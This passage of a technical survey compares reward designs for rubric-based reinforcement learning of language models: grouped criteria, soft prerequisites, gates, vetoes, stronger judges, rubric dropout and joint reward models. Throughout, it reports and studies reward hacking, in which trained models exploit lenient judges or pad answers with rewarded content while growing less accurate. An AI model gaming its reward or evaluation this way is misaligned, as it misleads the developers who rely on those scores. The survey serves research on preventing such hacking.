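Complementarity between grouped criteria may not explain the improvement, because two rewards without strict conjunction did equally well. In the partial-credit version, the judge gave each group 0, 1, 2 or 3 points instead of a pass or fail. The overall-rating version was the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues had tried. Neither design guarantees that criteria are complements, and the study did not measure second differences in the ratings. The researchers say that they don't claim strict conjunction is better. In their view, the successful versions are alike because none of them scores each criterion alone and adds up the results.

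In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues argue for itemised rewards because partial credit on several criteria gives training more to work with than a binary outcome or a single holistic score. The medical experiment with a single group supports this argument against binary verdicts, which gave identical rewards to the responses in most sets. It doesn't support the argument against a rating from 1 to 10, which had a higher rubric coverage score than the itemised sum (34.9 compared with 32.1). A single rating can reflect partial success, although it doesn't show developers which criteria the answer met.

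The comparison also changes the judge's task, from giving a verdict on each criterion under the weighted sum to deciding whether several criteria all held under the grouped rule. A judge might apply the same criteria more strictly when it considers them jointly, and that alone could change what the model learns. Multiplying the per-criterion verdicts in software would have tested the combination rule by itself.

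All the evaluators were language models too. On HealthBench's physician judgements, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an agreement score of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On whether responses were suitably complex, it scored only 0.45, compared with the average physician's 0.57. GPT-5.6-luna also scored the weighted sum lowest but ranked the alternatives differently. It gave the untrained model 33.7, the weighted sum 14.4, the full method 20.3, the overall rating 21.6 and the grouped original criteria 22.4. The judges also differed on whether the full method had improved or worsened the model. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the full method's medical answers in about two-thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

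### Prerequisites that reduce credit

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* by keeping a separate score for each criterion and changing only the formula that combines the scores. Their concern is that the credit a response deserves on one criterion can depend on whether it meets another. For example, citing evidence for a claim deserves little credit if the claim is false.

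They had a language model draw a graph for each rubric, with a link from each prerequisite (the parent) to the criterion that depends on it (the child). The judge's scores are numbers between 0 and 1. For a child with one parent, the adjusted score is

(child's score) × [parent's score + (1 − parent's score) · λ],

where λ is the fraction of the child's credit that survives if the parent fails completely. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. They set it to 0 for an "activation" link, in which the child applies only when the parent holds. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total positive weight.

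Suppose a response scores 0.9 for using evidence but 0.49 for factual accuracy, a strong prerequisite. A plain sum counts the evidence at 0.9, a hard gate that closes below 0.5 counts it at zero, and the soft rule counts it at 0.53. If the accuracy score rises to 0.51, the hard gate counts the evidence at 0.9 and the soft rule counts it at 0.55. A small judging error near the threshold therefore changes the credit for evidence much more under the hard gate.

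If every criterion is desirable and has a positive weight, this rule is monotone and supermodular, because each adjusted score is built from sums and products of non-negative terms. For a parent and child that each pass or fail, the second difference is (1 − λ) times the child's weight. With a weight of 1, that gives 0.4 for a weak prerequisite and 0.8 for a strong one, compared with 0 for a plain sum and 1 for a hard gate.

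Penalties can break monotonicity. Suppose a response gains 0.5 for giving clinical advice but loses 1 if it gives advice without a note about uncertainty. Before normalisation, its reward is 0 with neither, −0.5 with advice alone, 0 with the note alone and 0.5 with both. The second difference is still positive, but adding advice without the note lowers the reward.

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on medical, writing and legal tasks, with three runs for each combination of model and rule. The table shows scores from a larger language-model judge, averaged over three benchmarks, one for each kind of task.

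| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Soft prerequisites | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than the weighted sum on all three benchmarks with both models. Judges from other companies ranked the methods in the same order. Human evaluators compared 250 pairs of answers and, leaving out ties, preferred the soft rule to the weighted sum 73% of the time.

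Further tests suggest that the choice of links matters. On HealthBench, the Qwen model scored 56.7 with a weighted sum and 62.9 with the soft rule. It scored 55.8 when the links were rearranged at random, so reducing credit does not help by itself. Using one value of λ for every link gave 60.4. Making the soft rule stricter also lowered performance. In these experiments, a moderate interaction between the right criteria did better than no interaction or a strict gate.

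Lv and colleagues suggest that hard gates discard valid credit when judges make mistakes, as the earlier arithmetic for ten criteria would predict. They had people label 300 cases in which one criterion depended on another. Where the condition was met, hard gates kept only 23% of the credit the dependent criterion should have earned, compared with 65% for the soft rule.

Another of their experiments helps explain why grouping worked in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The researchers wrote each prerequisite into the text of the criterion that depended on it, then used an ordinary weighted sum. Averaged over the two models, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, while the soft rule reached 73.3 and hard gates only about 64. Stating a condition to the judge in words therefore beat the plain weighted sum in both papers, but multiplying separate verdicts did not. A judge that considers the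 conditions together can perhaps overlook a trivial shortfall or allow for its own uncertainty, whereas any single error removes the credit when verdicts are multiplied.

The two papers tested somewhat different things. Lv and colleagues evaluated their models mainly with rubrics similar to the training ones, and their main results include no equivalent of the separate appropriateness score. Their method also needs an accurate graph. Two people checked 180 links and judged 92% of them valid, but they didn't look for missing links. The graph also can't represent alternatives. If either of two treatments is acceptable, having one makes the other less valuable, but the method only removes credit for missing prerequisites.

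### Gates that tolerate a partial failure

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, soften a gate in a different way. They train models to answer questions about images, using rubrics with essential and additional criteria. The reward is a weighted sum of the response's scores, but a gate sets it to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5. One essential criterion may be only partly met (at least 0.5 but below 1), but if two or more are, the reward is also zero.

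This rule is supermodular when every essential criterion either passes or fails, but not when criteria can receive partial scores. Suppose a rubric has only two criteria, both essential and equally weighted, and a partly met criterion scores 0.5. The rewards are as follows.

| | Second fails | Second partly met | Second fully met |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First partly met | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
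| First fully met | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

Between the partly and fully met levels, the second difference is 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0 = −0.5, so the criteria are substitutes there. Completing the second criterion adds 0.75 if the first is partly met, because it opens the gate, but only 0.25 if the first is complete, because the gate is already open. Elsewhere in the table the criteria are complements, since raising the first from failing to partly met adds 0.75 if the second is complete and nothing if the second is only partly met. The rule is therefore monotone in these scores but neither supermodular nor submodular.

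Multiplying the two scores would also allow partial credit and would be supermodular. The reward would be 1 when both criteria are fully met, 0.5 when one is fully met and the other half met, and 0.25 when both are half met. The product isn't necessarily a better reward, because tolerating one partial failure may be sensible if judges often deduct half a point from good answers.

The scores that enter the gate also depend on the other responses in the same GRPO group. Many automatic checks give nearly every response a score above 0.9, so Yu and colleagues stretch the differences within the group before applying the gate. Suppose seven responses score 0.95 on both essential criteria and an eighth scores 0.90 on both. With a threshold of 0.5, their formula changes 0.95 to 1 and 0.90 to 0.5. The eighth response then counts as only partly meeting both criteria and receives nothing. If all eight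 had scored 0.90, each would have received full marks. Monotonicity and supermodularity describe how the gate treats the stretched scores, so they don't guarantee that a response with high original scores gets a high reward.

A gate also depends heavily on accurate verdicts, so where possible, Yu and colleagues have a language model extract a value from the response without seeing the correct answer, and then check the value with a program. On responses that discussed a problem but never gave a final answer, undeserved credit fell from 15.1% when the language model judged the value itself to 11.5% with this method.

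Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of questions. Their complete method averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 over 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for training that rewarded only a correct final answer. The paper tests changes to the judge but doesn't compare training with and without the gate. The improvement could therefore come from the extra criteria, the stretched scores or the more reliable verdicts.

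### Vetoes combined with other rules

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, use a veto against reward hacking. In early training runs, their model learned to exploit particular criteria. They examined responses with unusually high rewards, identified the recurring tricks and wrote a rubric to detect them. In later stages, a response that failed this rubric could lose the reward from every other criterion. They report that training became more stable and could continue for longer. Because they introduced the rubric and the veto together, the result doesn't show whether subtracting a large penalty for failing the rubric would have worked equally well.

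Their framework includes three other nonlinear rules, described in words:

- Saturation reduces the reward for excelling on one criterion beyond a threshold, which creates no interaction if it applies to each criterion separately.
- Pairwise terms can make two criteria either complements or substitutes, depending on the sign of the term.
- A further function increases the differences between high scores. It can make criteria complements if it applies to their total, but not if it applies to each one separately.

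Combining these rules can remove a property that each has alone. A veto over a plain sum is supermodular and the square root of a sum is submodular, but the reward v · √(a + b) is neither. Here a and b are two criteria, and v is a veto equal to 1 for pass and 0 for fail. The veto and a are complements because a adds nothing when v = 0, while a and b are substitutes when v = 1.

Huang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on just over 5,000 examples. The model's average over seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following rose from 65.3 to 70.5, but its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 83.6 to 81.7. The training also used a large collection of rubrics, selected examples and two stages, so these changes can't be attributed to the veto or to any interaction between criteria.

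## Training experiments that change what is measured or how attributes are learned

Grouping, gating and saturation all change how a reward combines its scores. A competing view holds that the combination rule matters less, and that models hack rewards mainly because the rubric omits important criteria, the judge makes mistakes or the attribute scores are poor. Several teams have kept a weighted sum or a single learned score and worked on one of these problems instead.

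### Separating judge errors from missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the first two causes separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science rubrics. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and one with the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, they compared both judges with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

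To measure judge error during training, they had the panel mark the same responses against the same rubrics and computed the reward with the same formula, so any gap between the two rewards comes from the verdicts. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and computed the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Both medical runs started at 0.21 on HealthBench, but the weak-judge run peaked at 0.29 after 200 steps and fell to 0.28, while the strong-judge run ended at 0.32.

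A better judge therefore prevented much of the hacking, even though the weighted sum was unchanged. The researchers also repeated the weak-judge medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, but the larger size did not help. The share of wrongly credited criteria rose by about 25 percentage points each time, as it had with the smallest model.

The kinds of mistake judges make also matter for conjunctive rules. A language model sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake, and in the largest category, at 33%, the response met only one of a criterion's two requirements. A criterion might require a drug's name and its maximum dose, and the judge would pass an answer that gave only the name. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, but the types occurred in nearly the same proportions. A judge asked for one verdict on several conditions may therefore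 give full credit when only some are met. Multiplying separate verdicts avoids this error, though a wrongly failed criterion then lowers the score more.

Using three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning signal that needs no judge. They sample responses with the rubric in the model's prompt, then compute how much less probable those responses become without it. The gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. Over each training run, the signal correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 or higher and peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak, so developers could use it to decide when to stop. With the medical rubric in its prompt, the untrained model earned 0.75 from the panel, while the model trained with the weak judge never earned more than 0.38 without the rubric, which showed that ability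 was not the main obstacle.

### Faults that no criterion records

Even a perfect judge would miss a fault that the rubric leaves out. To look for such faults, the researchers had the panel compare the untrained medical model with the one trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

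| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The overall rating fell more than twice as much with the weak judge as with the good one in medicine, and about five times as much in science. Judge error therefore explains only part of the decline, since the rating also fell with the good judge.

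Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from what the rubrics reward. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require correctness or the absence of a fault made up 8.6%. During training, the model's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

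However, the instructions for the comparison without a rubric also set criteria. They named the first five qualities in the table and required the panel to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, giving 5 for one or two minor ones and 1 for five or more. An answer three times as long with the same proportion of false claims would therefore get a lower rating. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the criteria that reward content tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims. The trained model may be no less accurate per claim, although its answers still contain more false claims.

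The evidence that unbalanced rubrics caused the decline is also correlational. On HealthBench, where criteria about faults have 22.5% of the weight, the panel preferred the trained model when judging with the rubric but the untrained model when judging without it in 33% of decided pairs, compared with 70% on the original prompts. This fits the explanation, but the prompts were different and the trained model's answers to them were shorter. The researchers did not retrain the model with more criteria about faults, and they ran each configuration only once.

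As Wang and Huang's theory implies, no combination rule can directly penalise a fault that no criterion records. If two answers about a drug get the same verdict on every criterion but one gives a false maximum dose, every rule gives them the same reward.

A rule can still make such faults more or less common, because they are often side effects of raising the measured scores. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria in four groups of five. A short answer meets every criterion in two groups. A long one meets 14 criteria without completing any group, and its extra material includes two false claims. The weighted sum is 0.5 for the short answer and 0.7 for the long one, so training encourages the long answer along with its false claims. If only complete groups earn credit, the short answer scores 0.5 and the long one scores 0.

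*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports this reply, since grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of a similar loss. But adding one criterion to the plain sum recovered almost as much, and most of the loss remained after either change.

### Scoring a random subset of criteria

Designers can also keep every criterion but vary which ones count. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are comparable. For example, a model might learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary because the judge scores such answers as well organised. With dropout, that habit earns reward only when the criterion about organisation is included.

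The effect on the average reward is simple before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Let ℓᵢ be a response's lead on criterion i, meaning the criterion's weight times the difference between the response's verdict and the group's average. If dropout removes each criterion independently with probability f, the response's total lead has

mean (1 − f) · Σ ℓᵢ and variance f(1 − f) · Σ ℓᵢ².

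Suppose f is 0.5. One response leads by 2 on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.5 on each of four. Both have an average lead of 1 under dropout, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion more than it slows broad improvement. They offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

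On average, then, the reward is still a weighted sum, but dividing by the standard deviation can change the balance between criteria. Suppose criterion A has weight 3, criterion B has weight 1, and a group contains four responses that differ only on these criteria: one meets both, one meets only A, one meets only B and one meets neither. With the full rubric, A affects the advantages three times as much as B. With f at 0.5, some steps keep B but not A, and GRPO then scales the differences on B up to full size. Averaged over all possible subsets, A has only about 1.5 times as much effect as B. Dropout therefore also evens out the weights, which could be harmful if A is the critical criterion.

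Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the medical models on HealthBench-Hard and the science models on ResearchQA, using prompts and criteria that were not in the training data. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers every 20 training steps. The table gives the average of its scores from steps 400 to 600, in percent.

| Subject | Model size | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
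|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine | 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine | 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout hardly changed the best score during training or the reward on the training prompts. It mainly slowed the decline after that peak. By step 600, the 8B science model had lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, and still lost 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped.

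The medical gains are small enough that chance could explain them. The researchers usually ran each condition once, but they ran 50% dropout twice on the 4B medical model. The first run scored 26.2 and the second 23.1, which is no better than training without dropout. The science gains at 8B are larger and appear at both dropout rates.

Dropout is less effective when criteria are near-duplicates. In one medical rubric, one criterion asked for an explanation involving ligament laxity and another required the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If dropout removes each with probability 0.5, both are removed only a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. Group dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons. The largest difference came from the 4B medical model, and it depends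 on which of the two ordinary dropout runs is used for comparison.

In medicine, dropout rates from 20% to 50% did at least as well as no dropout, but 60% did slightly worse, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what mattered. The stronger judge also marked answers against a rubric, so these tests show whether improvements hold up under a better judge and new criteria, but not whether dropout reduces faults that no criterion mentions.

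### Learning overall preferences and attributes together

Reward models fitted to comparisons have a different problem. Because the labels do not give reasons, the model may learn a shortcut that fails on new kinds of prompt. The hybrid in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, which appeared in 2025 and at ICLR in 2026, adds attribute scores to the training data. Its two sets of heads share one network, and training minimises

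the Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons + the squared error on attribute scores.

The two datasets can contain different prompts. The attribute data mostly came from HelpSteer2, in which people scored about 20,000 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Developers can then use the overall head alone, the mean of the attribute heads, or an average of the two. The mean is additive and rewards extra complexity and verbosity as if more were always better.

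The researchers give two theoretical arguments. The first describes both kinds of head as directions in the space of features. They split the average attribute direction into a part that points along the overall direction and a remainder. If the two directions are positively related and the features are bounded, every response satisfies

average attribute score ≥ c · (overall score) − ε,

where c is a non-negative constant and ε limits the effect of the remainder. They conclude that a high overall score guarantees respectable attribute scores.

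How much the inequality guarantees depends on ε. If c is 0.5 and ε is 2, it guarantees only that two responses with overall scores of 4 and 2 have attribute averages of at least 0 and −1, respectively. The first could average 0.2 and the second 1.5, so the response with the higher overall score could be worse on the attributes. The inequality also does not make the reward monotone in the attributes. Because the proof treats the features as fixed, it does not show that joint training produces better features.

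The second argument does concern the shared network. Comparisons and attribute scores both carry information about its parameters, so using both reduces the variance of the estimates. For a single parameter, the variance is one divided by the information, so if comparisons supply 4 units and attribute scores add 2, it falls from 1/4 to 1/6. The general proof applies the same idea to matrices. It assumes plenty of data and a network that can fit both kinds of label without bias. If the attribute labels bias the features, the added error could outweigh the reduction in variance. In one test, giving the attribute loss ten times the usual weight made the overall head slightly less accurate than an ordinary reward model.

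The researchers tested generalisation with reward models built on Gemma 2B and trained on comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. The table gives accuracy on new comparisons from that collection and from two others, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. GRM is a competing method that also trains the network to generate text.

| Training comparisons | Test | Ordinary | GRM | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
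| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 68.8% | 71.3% | 72.9% |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 75.1% | 77.4% |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 69.1% | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.0% |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4% | 79.6% | 83.2% |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 71.2% | 73.4% | 73.4% |

The joint model did much better on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but only matched GRM or narrowly beat it on MT-Bench. It also learned from scored responses that the other models did not have. A smaller experiment partly controls for this by deriving the comparisons from the same scored responses. In that experiment, the joint model's overall head averaged 56.4% on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, compared with 52.9% for an ordinary model.

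Adding 40,000 comparisons to the training of Mistral 7B also improved the attribute heads, raising the accuracy of their averaged scores on RM-Bench from 52.0% to 64.4%. A separate attribute model was barely better than guessing on that benchmark, so its scores would have given a combination rule little reliable information.

In the main training test, the researchers trained reward models on one dataset and used them to score a language model's answers to prompts from another. A larger reward model supplied the "gold" score. The researchers first averaged the scores of separately trained overall and attribute models. This helped under PPO, but in best-of-N selection it did worse than the overall model alone because the attribute scores were weak. With the joint model, the gold score rose under both methods, even when they used only its overall head. When the base model was the stronger Mistral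 7B, the ordinary reward model showed no clear reward hacking either, although the joint model still reached higher gold scores.

The researchers explain the original failure with attribute scores recorded during training. When they trained against the ordinary reward model, only complexity and verbosity rose, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. When they trained against the joint model's overall head, all five rose. These scores are not an independent check, because they came from the joint model's own attribute heads, which share a network with the reward used in the second case. GPT-4o also rated the language model trained with the joint reward above the one trained with the ordinary reward in 71% to 76% of comparisons. The prompts for these comparisons came from the same collection as the reward model's training data, and GPT-4o was instructed to count level of detail as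 a merit.

### Giving less weight to noisy attributes

Another remedy keeps the attribute scores and changes their weights. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model rate responses from about 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules, such as not stereotyping people by race, gender or sexual orientation. For each rule, they computed the entropy of its ratings,

H = −Σ p · log p,

where p is the share of responses that received each rating. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the response that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another, though each figure rests on only ten rules.

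The method gives each rule a weight proportional to e^(−H/2), where H is the rule's entropy. Three rules with entropies of 0.5, 1 and 2 would get weights of 0.44, 0.35 and 0.21. The weights add up to one and are never negative, so the reward is monotone in the ratings. Li and colleagues report that the method beats equal weights, random weights and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench's safety comparisons. Once the ratings exist, computing the weights requires no further training.

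Entropy is an imperfect guide to reliability, however. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, yet it cannot distinguish any two responses. A rule that uses all its ratings equally often has maximum entropy, but it could be perfectly accurate if it gave the higher ratings to every preferred response. Under the paper's theorem, fitting the weights to comparisons leaves a rule's weight near zero if the rule does not rate preferred responses higher than rejected ones. The theorem concerns uninformative rules, and high entropy alone does not make a rule uninformative.

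### Comparing and combining the remedies

The remedies have different requirements, and the researchers tested them against different standards.

| Change | What it needs | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | More money for each verdict | A three-model panel, with and without the rubric |
| Random subsets of criteria | A rubric with enough criteria | A stronger judge with new prompts and criteria |
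| Joint training | Attribute scores for some responses | New comparisons and a larger reward model |
| Weights from entropy | Ratings of many responses | Safety comparisons |
| Grouping or prerequisites | Correct groups or links between criteria | Physicians' separate criteria, or language-model judges |

These differences make it impossible to rank the remedies by their reported gains. It is more useful to compare them by the failure each one addresses. A stronger judge reduces undeserved credit, and joint training can improve the scores that enter the combination rule. Grouping changes the reward the model gets for a given set of scores, so in principle it can be used with either.

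The papers on the first four remedies do not test them with a supermodular rule. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to a combined test. The extra criterion raised appropriateness by 8.2 points under the weighted sum and by 6.3 under the full grouped method, which suggests that the criterion and the grouping address partly different problems.

Dropout could also soften a conjunctive rule. As before, qᵢ is 1 if a response meets criterion i and 0 if not. Suppose dropout removes each criterion in a group independently with probability f, and the group pays 1 if every remaining criterion holds, or if none remain. The group's average reward is then the product, over all its criteria, of

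f + (1 − f) · qᵢ.

A response that fails one criterion receives f on average, and one that fails two receives f². The average reward is still supermodular, with a second difference of (1 − f)² for a group of two, but it now gives partial credit. In the earlier example, where a model meets each of six criteria half the time, a response earned the group's reward 1 time in 64. With f at 0.5, a response would earn the reward about 18% of the time, so training would have many more rewarded responses to learn from.

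An answer that lacked only the critical criterion would also be rewarded half the time. Designers could prevent this by never dropping that criterion, which Yang and colleagues mention but did not try.
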